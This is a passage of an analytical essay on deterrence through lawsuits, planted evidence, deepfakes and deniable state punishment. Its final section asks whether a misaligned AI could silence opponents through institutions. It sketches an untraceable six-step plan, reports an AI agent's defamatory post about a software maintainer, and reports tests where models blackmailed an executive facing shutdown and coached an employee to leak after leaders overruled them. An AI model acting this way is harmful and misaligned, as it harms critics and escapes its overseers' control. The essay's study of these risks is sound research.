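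The hesitation did not last. Fiefia beat a state senator whom Leading the Future had supported, and plans to revive his bill. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The count is weak evidence of how strict the bills were, and many states have turned to narrower measures after governors vetoed broader ones. But Illinois passed the first law requiring outside safety audits of AI developers, a requirement that Bores and his co-sponsor had left out of the RAISE Act.

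Legislators had also prepared for this kind of pressure through a private chat group that Bores had started, in which nine Democrats from seven states compared what lobbyists were telling them. One member, Monique Priestley of Vermont, said in Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) that the group made her feel less intimidated about working on AI bills. Public First's money may have helped more, since legislators could see that sponsoring an AI bill had brought Bores more support than opposition. Public First probably could not afford to defend many candidates on that scale.

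A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group now seems unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that before the November election, AI committees had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI committees backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Legislators therefore have less reason to fear the industry's money than they did a year ago.

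### What anti-SLAPP laws can stop

Most American states have an anti-SLAPP law. California's, which dates from 1992, lets a defendant ask a judge to strike out a claim over speech on a public issue unless the plaintiff shows a probability of winning. Discovery normally stops while the judge decides, and a defendant who succeeds can recover legal costs from the plaintiff.

Suppose the blogger can make this request for $40,000 and has an 80% chance of success. She can afford it, and she gets the money back if she succeeds. If she fails, she still faces a $300,000 defence, so the law reduces her risk of ruin from near certainty to 20%. It does less to discourage the company, which would hardly notice an extra $40,000.

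Anti-SLAPP laws would have done little in most of these cases. North Dakota doesn't have one. OpenAI had not sued the nonprofits, so a judge had no claim to strike out, and the nonprofits could only object to the subpoenas. Hogan's claim was strong enough to persuade a jury. Anti-SLAPP laws also don't restrict campaign spending, which American courts protect as a form of speech.

The European Union's 2024 directive on SLAPPs gave member states until May 2026 to let courts dismiss clearly unfounded claims early, award defendants their costs and penalise abusive plaintiffs. But the directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, which Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025* puts at 8.5%, or about 111, of the 1,303 recorded cases. Governments can choose to protect defendants in domestic cases too. CASE's figures stop at the end of 2024, so they can't yet show whether the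 directive works.

Greenpeace International, which is based in Amsterdam, has sued Energy Transfer for damages in the Netherlands, testing European protection against a suit from outside the EU. In August 2026, after a ruling by North Dakota's supreme court, Gion ordered Greenpeace International to withdraw any claim in the Dutch case that the American suit lacks a legal foundation, and barred it from seeking compensation that would offset the jury's award. The directive lets European courts refuse to enforce an abusive foreign judgment, but Greenpeace's American organisations have no such protection at home.

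### Suits with merit

Companies and politicians object that campaigners call any unwelcome lawsuit a SLAPP. They have a point, because critics sometimes publish falsehoods or invade people's privacy, and a rich plaintiff has the same right to a remedy as a poor one. A well-founded claim can still serve as exemplary punishment, just as the tax charges against Yukos could be both true and selective. Warren and Thiel spoke openly of deterrence, and juries found for the plaintiffs in both cases.

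If courts had judged suits by motive, Hogan would have been denied a remedy because of who was paying his lawyers. Under most anti-SLAPP laws, courts mainly consider whether the claim is strong enough to go ahead, which protects plaintiffs like him but leaves critics exposed when they have made a real mistake. A company can sue a critic over a mistake and ignore the same mistake in a friendly newspaper.

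Businesses in California misused anti-SLAPP motions to delay consumers' claims against them, and in 2003 the legislature exempted many lawsuits over advertising and other commercial speech from these motions.

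## False evidence that starts a prosecution or a disgrace

Unlike Energy Transfer and Hulk Hogan, an accuser with false evidence may never have to persuade a jury, because an arrest, a suspension, an account ban or a news story often comes before anyone tests the evidence. By the time someone disproves it, the target may have lost a job or spent years in prison.

Suppose a school district receives a recording of a principal making racist remarks and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is real. Keeping a racist principal would do the district 100 units of harm through public anger and lawsuits, while suspending an innocent one would do it 20. The district does not count the harm to the principal. Its expected harm is 30 if it keeps him and 14 if it suspends him, so it suspends him even though it thinks the recording is probably fake. It would do the same at any chance above 17% that the recording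 is real.

### Letters on an activist's computer

On 1 January 2018, violence broke out near the Indian village of Bhima Koregaon during the commemoration of a battle. The police blamed a banned Maoist party and eventually arrested 16 activists, lawyers and academics. They accused some of plotting to kill Prime Minister Narendra Modi, citing letters on a computer they had seized from the activist Rona Wilson.

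Wilson's lawyers hired Arsenal Consulting, an American digital forensics firm. *Report I*, by the firm's president (Spencer, 2021), concluded that an attacker had controlled the computer for just over 22 months and put the incriminating letters in a hidden folder. None of the ten most important documents had the identifier that Windows normally assigns when someone creates or first opens a file. Some came from a newer version of Microsoft Word than any Wilson had installed. *NIA Denies Hacking Rona Wilson's Laptop In Bhima Koregaon Case* (Hakim, 2021) reported that the attacker added the last file a day before the police search.

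Arsenal was working for the defence, but Spencer says other competent analysts could replicate almost all of its findings from the same disk images. The Register (2021) reports that Arsenal later found 14 planted documents on the laptop of another defendant, the lawyer Surendra Gadling. SentinelLabs' *ModifiedElephant APT and a Decade of Fabricating Evidence* describes the same attacker placing evidence on several unrelated victims' computers within about fifteen minutes.

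No court has decided who was behind the planted evidence. SentinelLabs does not name a culprit but says the activity "aligns sharply with Indian state interests" and that the attacks correlate with arrests in politically charged cases. According to Newslaundry's *Pune police planted false evidence on computers of Bhima Koregoan accused* (2022), researchers later found that someone had added a recovery email address to three defendants' hacked accounts, and that the address contained the full name of a Pune police official closely involved in the case. ThePrint reports that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelLabs said there was "a provable connection" between the people who arrested the activists and those who planted the evidence. The anthropologist Alpa Shah thinks hackers for hire probably planted the files, which would not settle who paid them.

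The National Investigation Agency (NIA), which took over the prosecution in 2020, denies Arsenal's findings. In the court filing that Hakim describes, it argued that Wilson had to explain how anyone could have hacked a device under his control, and that he had not named the person who supposedly framed him. It also said judges could not consider Arsenal's report before the trial because it was not among the documents in the charge sheet.

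But the trial has not begun. In May 2026 the court had still not formally set out the charges, according to The Quint. The prosecution has 370 witnesses, and the Supreme Court said in 2024 that a trial would take "years and years and years", ThePrint reports. Indian anti-terrorism law makes bail hard to get if the accusations look true on their face, so untested files can keep someone in prison. Wilson spent more than six years in prison before he got bail.

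Another defendant, the Jesuit priest Stan Swamy, died in custody in 2021 at 84, according to Outlook India's *Seven Years On, Bail Finally For Sagar Gorkhe & Ramesh Gaichor*. Bar & Bench's *Bhima Koregaon trial yet to start* reports that Gadling won bail in May 2026 but stayed in jail because of a separate arson case. In August the NIA failed to get bail cancelled for four others who had attended a meeting with fellow defendants, Joshi reports in *NIA Court Rejects Bail Cancellation Plea Against Sudha Bharadwaj, 3 Others*.

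If Arsenal is right, whoever planted the files came close to telishment, though many of the people most likely to see the case as a warning think the defendants are innocent. The case could still frighten them. They would learn that obeying the law does not protect an activist, but they might expect to be safe if they gave up activism.

### A principal's voice

In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to insult Black students and Jews. The Banner reported that an Instagram account with more than 340,000 followers posted it. The school district temporarily removed Eiswert from the school, and he received threats.

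Police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, that April. According to GZERO Media, they alleged that he had used the school's internet connection to search for AI tools and had sent emails about the recording. Outside analysts also found signs that AI had generated part of the recording. Eiswert had been looking into a suspicious payment that Darien had authorised, so Darien probably wanted to retaliate against him or get rid of him. There is no sign that Darien wanted to warn other principals.

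In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, accepting that there was enough evidence to convict him but not admitting guilt. Prosecutors dropped charges of theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. They asked for six months in jail and the judge gave him four, according to KVIA. *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced* (Segelbaum, 2026) reports that a federal court has since sentenced him for a separate child sex crime.

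The fake recording achieved its immediate purpose, and exposing it did not undo all the damage. On the day of the plea, Eiswert said he was "slowly rebuilding" his professional career, according to FOP Lodge 4's *‘Life will never be the same’*.

### Status reports from a Chinese police operation

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". These reports described a campaign against critics of the Communist Party that relied heavily on getting other institutions to act against them, or on pretending to be those institutions. OpenAI compared some of the claims with public evidence:

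| What the user described | Result | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forged US county court papers, sent to a social media platform to get content removed | Attempt not completed, though an official thought it "showed potential" | None |
| Operators posing as US immigration officials, who warned a dissident that his or her statements were illegal | Not stated | None |
| Thousands of reports to X against the dissident Hui Bo | User claimed that X restricted the account | X had restricted it by November 2025, for unknown reasons |
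| False reports and over 50 fake accounts used against a pro-Taiwan account | Not stated | Account still active in November 2025 |
| A fake obituary and gravestone photos for the dissident Jie Lijian | Spread online | Voice of America reported the rumour in 2023 |

The false reports are more likely to have worked than the other attempts to make an institution punish someone. A platform that gets millions of complaints has to handle many of them automatically, so a large number of false ones may be more effective than one good forgery. The user suggested that AI-generated "screenshots" accompanied some of the reports. Only X could say whether the complaints against Hui caused the restriction.

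Much of this evidence is the user's own account, and CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* notes that it comes from a single ChatGPT account. The user was writing progress reports for superiors and so had a reason to exaggerate. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up, which would be specific deterrence if true, but OpenAI could not confirm this. According to the reports, fewer than 150 of the more than 50,000 posts that the user's unit made on Western platforms got over 300 shares or comments.

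### Can people or software tell?

People are only slightly better than chance at recognising synthetic media. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants did a little better with audio (62%) than with video (57%). In a 2025 experiment by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, people who heard a real voice and its AI clone thought both voices belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. AI tools have improved since these studies, so people would probably do worse today.

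Detection software often fails on fakes unlike those in its training data. The Deepfake-Eval-2024 benchmark contains fakes that circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on it than on older academic tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

Even a good detector can mislead if most of the material it checks is real. Spencer told Olson that about 95% of claims that someone forged or planted digital evidence turn out to be baseless. If 50 of 1,000 disputed recordings are fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 10% of real recordings will flag 45 fakes and 95 real recordings. About two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

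Tracing where a file came from often reveals more than studying how it looks or sounds. The letters on Wilson's computer might have seemed genuine to any reader, but the disk contained traces of how they got there. In Maryland, police had email records and internet searches. A forged court order can be even easier to expose, because a clerk can look up the case number. But somebody has to make these checks, and they take time. Police arrested Darien about three months after the recording appeared, while Arsenal's first report came out more than two and a half years after Wilson's arrest.

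### What courts have done

In September 2025 Victoria Kolakowski, a judge in Alameda County, California, dismissed a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. She noticed the fake because it was crude, with a flat voice and mouth movements that did not match the words. The case is therefore little help in estimating how many better fakes go undetected. Most court sanctions involving AI have instead been for citing cases that a chatbot invented.

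American federal courts set a low bar for admitting a recording. Whoever offers it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic, and a witness who recognises the voice can be sufficient. The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence has considered two changes:

- Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The public could comment on it until February 2026, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. It is aimed at openly acknowledged AI output, such as a computer analysis of an accident, so it would do little against forgeries.
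- A draft addition to Rule 901 deals with forgeries directly. A party who alleges that AI fabricated an item would first have to produce some evidence of this. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. In 2025 the committee decided to hold this draft in reserve.

Louisiana has moved faster. Since August 2025 its lawyers have had to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it.

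None of these rules would help much in the early stages. The federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant or a grand jury decides whether to charge someone, and they don't apply at all to a school district or a social media company. An employer can still limit the damage by investigating before it names the accused employee, and a platform can do so by having a person review an account before banning it.

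### Calling real evidence fake

As convincing fakes become easier to make, a guilty person can more plausibly claim that a real recording is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". In 2023 Tesla's lawyers, defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash, argued that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about its driver-assistance system might be deepfakes. The judge found the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for what they really said.

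Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians regain support by falsely dismissing a scandal as misinformation. The tactic won back some support when participants had read a report of the scandal, but it mostly failed when they had seen a video. The experiments involved more than 15,000 Americans and ran between 2020 and 2022, and viewers may trust video less now.

Wider doubt about recordings would also make punishment less likely to backfire. Hess and Martin argue that repression backfires only when news of an injustice reaches enough people. If a government can persuade its supporters that a video of police beating a prisoner is synthetic, it no longer needs to stop the video from spreading.

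Honest denials also lose credibility. Eiswert said from the start that the recording was fake, but a guilty principal would probably have said the same. If an innocent person always denies a recording and a guilty one denies it 90% of the time, a denial raises the probability of innocence from 50% to only 53%.

### Why a true leak may work better

A forger who alters a real document risks exposure if the target still has the original. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed that hackers had stolen a document from the journalist David Satter and altered it before publishing it. The changes made articles by Alexei Navalny and other Kremlin critics look like part of a foreign-funded project. The researchers proved the alteration by comparing the two versions.

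If the hackers had published only real documents, there would have been no forgery to expose. Suppose a campaigner has written 10,000 emails over several years, and five of them look bad on their own. A thief could publish only those five. Forensic tests would confirm that they were authentic, and she could not honestly deny writing them. The leak would still mislead, as a selective prosecution on true charges does, because readers would not see her other 9,995 emails or anyone else's worst five.

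Publishing some of a campaigner's real emails may frighten her colleagues more than a forgery would, since they have probably also written something they would hate to see in a newspaper. She could put the emails in context by publishing the rest, but that would expose everyone who had written to her in confidence.

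## Punishment that hides its author: deniability against deterrence

Stolen emails frighten a campaigner's colleagues only if they can guess why the thief chose her. If they think a hacker picked her at random, they may change their passwords but have no reason to change what they say in public. Whoever was behind the theft could explain the choice, but any explanation would narrow the list of suspects.

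To be deterred, onlookers need some idea of what conduct was punished and must expect it to be punished again, but they often don't need to know who arranged the punishment. Reporters who believe that writing about the harbour gets people beaten up will avoid the subject, whether they blame smugglers or the police.

The punisher's identity matters more when the offence is annoying one particular person, as in the lawsuit against Gawker that Peter Thiel secretly funded. People who know who the punisher is can also tell when the danger has passed, for example when he dies or loses his job.

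### The deterrent margin

As in the earlier example of arbitrary arrests, deterrence depends on the deterrent margin, which is the penalty multiplied by the extra risk of punishment that defiance brings.

Suppose 4% of a town's shopkeepers face a ruinous tax investigation each year, and shopkeepers count an investigation as a loss of 50. A property developer secretly sends the tax office information about shopkeepers who oppose his plans, raising their risk to 5%. The deterrent margin is 1% of 50, or 0.5, which would deter hardly anyone. But if rumour convinces shopkeepers that his opponents face a 20% risk, the margin rises to 16% of 50, or 8.

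| What shopkeepers believe | Risk for the developer's opponents | Risk for other shopkeepers | Deterrent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 5% | 4% | 0.5 |
| The tax office investigates his opponents | 20% | 4% | 8 |
| The tax office is after all shopkeepers | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Investigations have nothing to do with him | 4% | 4% | 0 |

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) offers some evidence that beliefs can silence people in this way. Its survey experiment in Kazakhstan found that perceived surveillance discouraged political expression. But respondents presumably knew that any surveillance would come from the state, so the experiment did not test whether a hidden punisher would have the same effect.

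The developer needs shopkeepers to connect the investigations with opposition to his plans, but their gossip about that connection also gives reporters and police a lead. Repeating the punishment makes the connection clearer but raises his risk of exposure. If each operation independently has a 10% chance of exposing him, seven operations carry a 52% chance of at least one exposure (1 − 0.9^7).

Assuming independence understates the risk of exposure, because seven investigations of his opponents form a pattern that a single investigation does not. If the risk starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points with each operation, the cumulative chance of exposure passes 50% at the fourth operation and reaches 87% by the seventh.

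He may still get away with it, because shopkeepers need much less evidence to be afraid than a court needs to convict. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that he is behind the investigations. His opponents' risk is 44% if he is and the usual 4% if he is not. The weighted average is 20%, the risk that produced a margin of 8, but a jury only 40% sure of his guilt would have to acquit him.

### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

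Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a victim who wants to retaliate but isn't sure who attacked her. Attribution means working out who was behind an act, and they were thinking mainly of cyberattacks. In the model, one of several potential attackers may get an opportunity to attack, and the victim sees some evidence and decides whether to retaliate. She gains from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one, so she retaliates only when she is sure enough. She can miss an attack, perceive one that never happened or blame the wrong attacker.

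Each attacker compares his gain with how much attacking raises his risk of retaliation. That increase is the deterrent margin with the penalty set at 1. False alarms shrink it, as arbitrary arrests do.

Attackers also protect one another without meaning to. Suppose a journalist has two enemies, a gangster with a 30% chance of attacking her and a banker with a 10% chance. If someone attacks her and the evidence fits both men equally well, she should think there is a 25% chance it was the banker. If the gangster becomes twice as likely to attack, that figure falls to 14%, so the banker can attack more safely. American officials say Russian military intelligence exploited this kind of suspicion in 2018, when it attacked the Winter Olympics using internet addresses from North Korea, which was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures.

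Better evidence can weaken deterrence. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, signs of an attack appear after 75% of real attacks and 25% of the time when nothing has happened. The victim retaliates after two-thirds of these signs, and the attacker attacks 25% of the time. Then the victim's investigators learn to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, which they find in a quarter of his attacks. Finding the code makes them certain, but when they don't find it, the other signs look more like a false alarm. The victim then retaliates after only a third of those signs, and the attacker attacks 33% of the time. Similarly, if detectives usually find phone records linking businessmen to the attackers they hire, a jury may hesitate to convict a businessman without such records.

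The model concerns states and applies only partly to individuals. Its attacker benefits from the attack itself and would be happy if nobody noticed it, whereas an exemplary punisher needs an audience. A government can also decide for itself when it is sure enough to retaliate, while a private victim usually has to persuade the police and a court, which require stronger proof. But police can search a suspect's home and question his accomplices, which one state can rarely do to another.

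Attackers in the model are less aggressive if the victim can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. Someone who can't identify an attacker may still be able to commit to a response that doesn't depend on knowing who did it. After a car bomb killed Daphne Caruana Galizia in Malta, 45 journalists from 18 news organisations continued her investigations. If reporters reliably did this, killing one of them to bury a story would bring it more attention, whether or not the police ever found the killer.

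### Denials that nobody believes

Deniability means that whoever arranged an act can disown it. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that many well-known covert operations were "apparent but not acknowledged", which they call implausible deniability. British officials in the 1960s similarly distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove that Britain was involved, from "deniable" ones, in which there was respectable evidence against Britain but ministers could still deny involvement in Parliament. President Nasser of Egypt knew so much about Britain's secret war against his interests in Yemen that he sent the people running it a Christmas card.

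Governments keep up such denials because an admission would invite condemnation and retaliation. De Buchet argues in *Crisis of Secrecy* (2025) that better attribution has improved NATO's collective response to Russia, and that Russia has countered by exploiting the ambiguity that remains when others can identify its operations but it doesn't acknowledge them. Duffield challenges explanations based on managing risk in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action* (2024). He thinks states use covert action to influence stories about security threats, especially among the audiences whose support keeps their governments in power.

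An implausible denial suits exemplary punishment because the audience still knows whom to fear and other governments have an excuse to do little. According to Cormac and Aldrich, when Israel bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007, the warning to Iran depended on nobody believing Israel's denials. The property developer gains less from being widely suspected, because he can't ignore a search warrant.

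Unacknowledged threats can also fail to reach the right people. British special forces raided Indonesian positions in the 1960s, but communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids did not deter it. And when people blame a punisher for every misfortune, they have trouble learning what to avoid. During the insurgency in Iraq, many believed that the CIA had paid looters to steal hospital equipment and ship it to Israel.

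### Guessing the reason

Nasser knew what Britain was doing and why, whereas Chinese journalists and lawyers usually know who has punished a colleague but have to guess the reason. The control parables that Stern and Hassid describe in *Amplifying Silence* are stories based on these guesses. According to *Week 13*, a set of course notes on the article, people seldom tell them online, where the state is watching. An ambiguous new regulation can prompt such a story even if nobody has been punished.

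*Pressing Back* (Hassid 2010) describes a case in which journalists had to guess what had prompted a punishment. In April 2003 the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* reported that staff at a detention centre for migrants had beaten a young designer, Sun Zhigang, to death. Police had picked him up for not carrying his residence permit. The outcry led the government to repeal the law behind such centres. Months later, police raided the paper, and two of its managers went to prison for corruption on weak evidence. Many journalists took this as retaliation for the Sun story, but the paper had also exposed a cover-up of the SARS epidemic. A cautious editor who did not know which report had caused the trouble might avoid both stories, and perhaps all reporting on police abuse and public health.

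When Hassid was writing, about 30 of China's more than 173,000 registered journalists (0.017%) were in prison. He thinks the authorities keep the limits vague on purpose, and he draws on the China scholar Perry Link, who argues that vague accusations frighten more people and make them change more of their behaviour. Uncertainty also gives power within newspapers to editors with good party connections, because they can better predict what the censors will do. Gueorguiev, Shao and Crabtree, in *Media Censorship*, likewise expect people without connections to censor themselves more, because they know less about the limits.

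But the control parables people build from guesswork can encourage risks as well as caution. If journalists decide that an editor went to prison because he had insulted a local official, they may conclude that the subject he covered is safe as long as they are polite. Some deliberately use the vagueness to play "edge ball", a table-tennis term for shots that just clip the table. A hidden punisher would have even less control over these stories, since people who don't know who he is can't work out what might have angered him.

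### Polonium and Novichok

Alexander Litvinenko, a former officer of Russia's security service, the FSB, fled to Britain in 2000. He accused the FSB of bombing Russian apartment blocks and worked for British intelligence. On 1 November 2006 he drank tea at a London hotel with two Russians, Andrei Lugovoi and Dmitry Kovtun. He died three weeks later. Doctors first suspected thallium, and scientists confirmed only hours before his death that the poison was radioactive polonium-210.

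Ordinary hospital radiation checks easily miss polonium, so whoever chose it probably hoped nobody would identify it. In the British officials' terms, the killing looks like a failed attempt at an untraceable operation. Once scientists found the polonium, they had reason to suspect a state, because making enough of it requires a nuclear reactor. It also left a trail through hotels and aircraft the two men had used. In 2016 a public inquiry concluded that they had killed Litvinenko, probably on the FSB's orders and with Vladimir Putin's approval. Russia denies it.

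Sergei Skripal, a colonel in Russian military intelligence, the GRU, spied for Britain. Russia jailed him, then pardoned him in 2010 and sent him to Britain in a prisoner exchange. On 4 March 2018 he and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury after GRU officers had put the nerve agent Novichok on his front door handle. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to them, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Two suspects denied involvement on Russian television, saying they had come to see the cathedral spire.

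Cormac and Aldrich count the Skripal attack as implausibly deniable. In December 2025 a public inquiry concluded that Putin must have authorised it and that it was partly a public statement of Russian power. But the first people to treat the Skripals suspected an opioid overdose, so the attackers may have hoped nobody would find the poison, as in Litvinenko's case.

Whatever the intention, the lesson of the Skripal attack was clearer than that of Litvinenko's poisoning, because Skripal was known mainly for betraying the GRU, while Litvinenko had offended powerful people in several ways. A second poisoning also made it harder to dismiss the first as exceptional. In February 2024 gunmen in Spain killed Maxim Kuzminov, a Russian pilot who had defected to Ukraine with his helicopter. Russia's foreign intelligence chief called him a "moral corpse" but did not claim the killing.

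The attack may have done less to convince people that obedience would keep them safe. Skripal had served time in prison and received a pardon, so spies considering a similar exchange could no longer assume it would protect them from further punishment. But he reportedly still advised Western intelligence services, which Russian officials might have regarded as a new offence. Officers still serving in Moscow were probably a more important audience, and they could reduce their risk by not spying for another country. Outsiders can't count how many decided against it.

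The harm to the punisher is easier to see. Britain expelled four Russian diplomats over Litvinenko, but after the Skripal attack more than 20 countries expelled a total of about 150 Russian officials. Journalists and police then identified the GRU officers, which helped investigators elsewhere. Bulgarian prosecutors charged three Russians, including another Skripal suspect, over the 2015 poisoning of an arms dealer. Czech police linked the two men who said they had visited Salisbury to see its cathedral to a fatal explosion at an ammunition depot in 2014. The exposure sum treats each operation as a separate gamble, so it leaves out the risk that a punisher who uses the same people again will lose several secrets at once.

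### Disowning the agent

Cesare Borgia dealt with the problem by blaming his agent. According to Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince*, Borgia took over the Romagna, an Italian region troubled by robbery and feuds, and gave full power there to Remirro de Orco, a cruel and energetic man who soon restored order. Borgia then feared that such harsh rule would make people hate him, so he set up a civil court under a respected president. To show that any cruelty had come from his minister, he had Remirro cut in two and left one morning in the square at Cesena, with a block of wood and a bloody knife beside him. Machiavelli writes that the sight left the people satisfied and stunned.

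Everyone knew Borgia had appointed Remirro, so Borgia was disowning responsibility for Remirro's harshness more than hiding their connection. If Machiavelli is right, Borgia kept the order that Remirro's punishments had created, while the dead Remirro took the blame for them.

Machiavelli was less certain at the time. Writing from Cesena as a Florentine envoy, he reported on 26 December 1502 that nobody really knew why Remirro had died, except that it had pleased Borgia, who showed that he could make and unmake men as he liked. Borgia accused Remirro of corrupt grain dealings. Remirro may also have been plotting with Borgia's rebellious captains, some of whom Borgia had strangled within a week. The neat explanation in *The Prince*, written about ten years later, may therefore be a kind of parable about control.

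Other officials, however, could have concluded that carrying out Borgia's wishes would not protect them. An agent who expects his employer to sacrifice him has good reason to keep copies of his orders. Russia instead rewarded Lugovoi, who won a seat in parliament a year after Litvinenko's death and later received a medal from Putin. Such rewards reassure other agents but make Russia's denials even less believable.

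Some states hire criminals instead. In January 2024 American prosecutors charged three people over a plot by Iran's intelligence ministry to murder an Iranian dissident, according to RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment*. Hired criminals may know less about who sent them, but they have little loyalty to their employer and can offer prosecutors what they know in return for a shorter sentence.

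## Could an AI deter opponents through human institutions?

If an AI system arranged for someone's punishment, there might be no person behind it to identify, whereas a hired criminal can tell prosecutors who paid him. Suppose a few legislators are drafting a bill to restrict a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The AI has no police or courts, but it can search public records and send messages, and prosecutors, employers and newspapers often act on information from strangers. It sends a prosecutor proof that the bill's main sponsor broke campaign finance rules. The sponsor resigns, and other legislators decide that supporting such bills is bad for their careers.

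To deter opponents through human institutions, an AI must have an aim that opponents threaten, choose a target whose fall other opponents will notice, and have a ground for complaint, true or false. An institution must then act on the complaint, the other opponents must draw the intended lesson, and the complaint must be untraceable to the AI. If each of these six steps had a 50% chance of success, the plan would work 1.6% of the time (0.5^6), but the real chances are unknown and the steps are not independent. By December 2026, AI systems had taken several of the steps separately, in tests or in real life, but there was no known case of an AI completing all six.

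### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, free charting software that programmers download about 130 million times a month. He and his colleagues were receiving so many poor contributions written with AI that they began requiring a human who understood the code to take part in each one. In February 2026 he rejected a contribution from "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent (a model that uses tools to act with little human direction). The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up agents on their own computers.

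The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information, then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The post presented invented details as facts, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026), a copy of Shambaugh's first post about the attack. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including that blog posts create a permanent record of bad behaviour and that one should "fight back". It later apologised.

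The agent may not have acted on its own. Six days after the attack, its operator came forward anonymously and called the agent a "social experiment" that ran with very little supervision. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down, but no instruction to attack anyone.

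The Shamblog, Shambaugh's blog, puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted autonomously, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. It also reports that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This suggests that software was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any time, and no outsider has seen the full logs.

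The attack persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually from people who had read its post but not his. But matplotlib did not accept the code, and its maintainers later decided it was not worth having.

There is also no sign that the attack frightened other maintainers. Later that month Golin (2026) opened a vote on whether NuttX, an operating system, should adopt matplotlib's AI policy, including its ban on posts by agents. The proposal does not mention the attack. In April Piotrowski (2026) brought up Shambaugh's story in *Generative AI policy for contributions to Biopython*, while contributors to that biology software were discussing their own rules. But a maintainer who quietly began accepting agents' code to avoid trouble would not appear in either discussion, and nobody seems to have surveyed maintainers.

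The agent appealed directly to the public under its own name instead of trying to get an institution to punish Shambaugh. Other maintainers could therefore easily see what had provoked the agent and whom to blame.

### Blackmail, reporting and coaching in tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models as email assistants at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Leading models blackmailed him in 65% to 96% of runs, according to VentureBeat. Fortune (2025) notes that the tests limited the models' choices to push them towards harmful acts, and Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real deployments at the time.

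Blackmail is a private threat, so it can stop the executive but cannot deter anyone else. Reporting someone to the authorities is closer to exemplary punishment. In another Anthropic test that year, Claude Opus 4, instructed to act boldly, emailed regulators about a fictional drug company's falsified trial results. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, a test that measures how often agents contact governments or the media after seeing evidence of great harm. But the models in these tests were reporting apparent wrongdoers, not people who wanted to restrict AI.

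Researchers who look only for blackmail could miss an AI that deters opponents through human institutions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) counts a response as blackmail only if the model contacts the person and implies a threat, so reporting the person to someone else does not count. That is a reasonable definition of blackmail, but a model that reported an opponent to the police without first warning them would not be counted.

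*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the test most like the scenario. It placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional version of Anthropic, where the model found evidence that the company was about to overstate how well a new AI resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards. Claude raised the problem with managers and then with the company's leaders, who told it to drop the matter. After the release, Claude tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

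The model then turned to a nervous junior employee, who had contacted it several times herself. It gave her the evidence, listed ways a human could pass it on, and warned her about the risk to her job. It also helped her write an innocent-looking question for a channel that other AI companies could read. She posted the question, and outside researchers asked the company to rerun its test.

A model that could not contact outsiders had therefore got a human to contact them. But it was trying to correct a misleading safety claim, not ruin a critic, and the correction would help people who want to restrict AI.

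Lynch and colleagues ran a version of this scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. In nine of the 260 runs, a model itself sent confidential information outside the company or tried to. The count excludes anything a human sent with a model's help, because the researchers have no reliable automatic way to detect when a model is coaching a person. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often models would work through a person.

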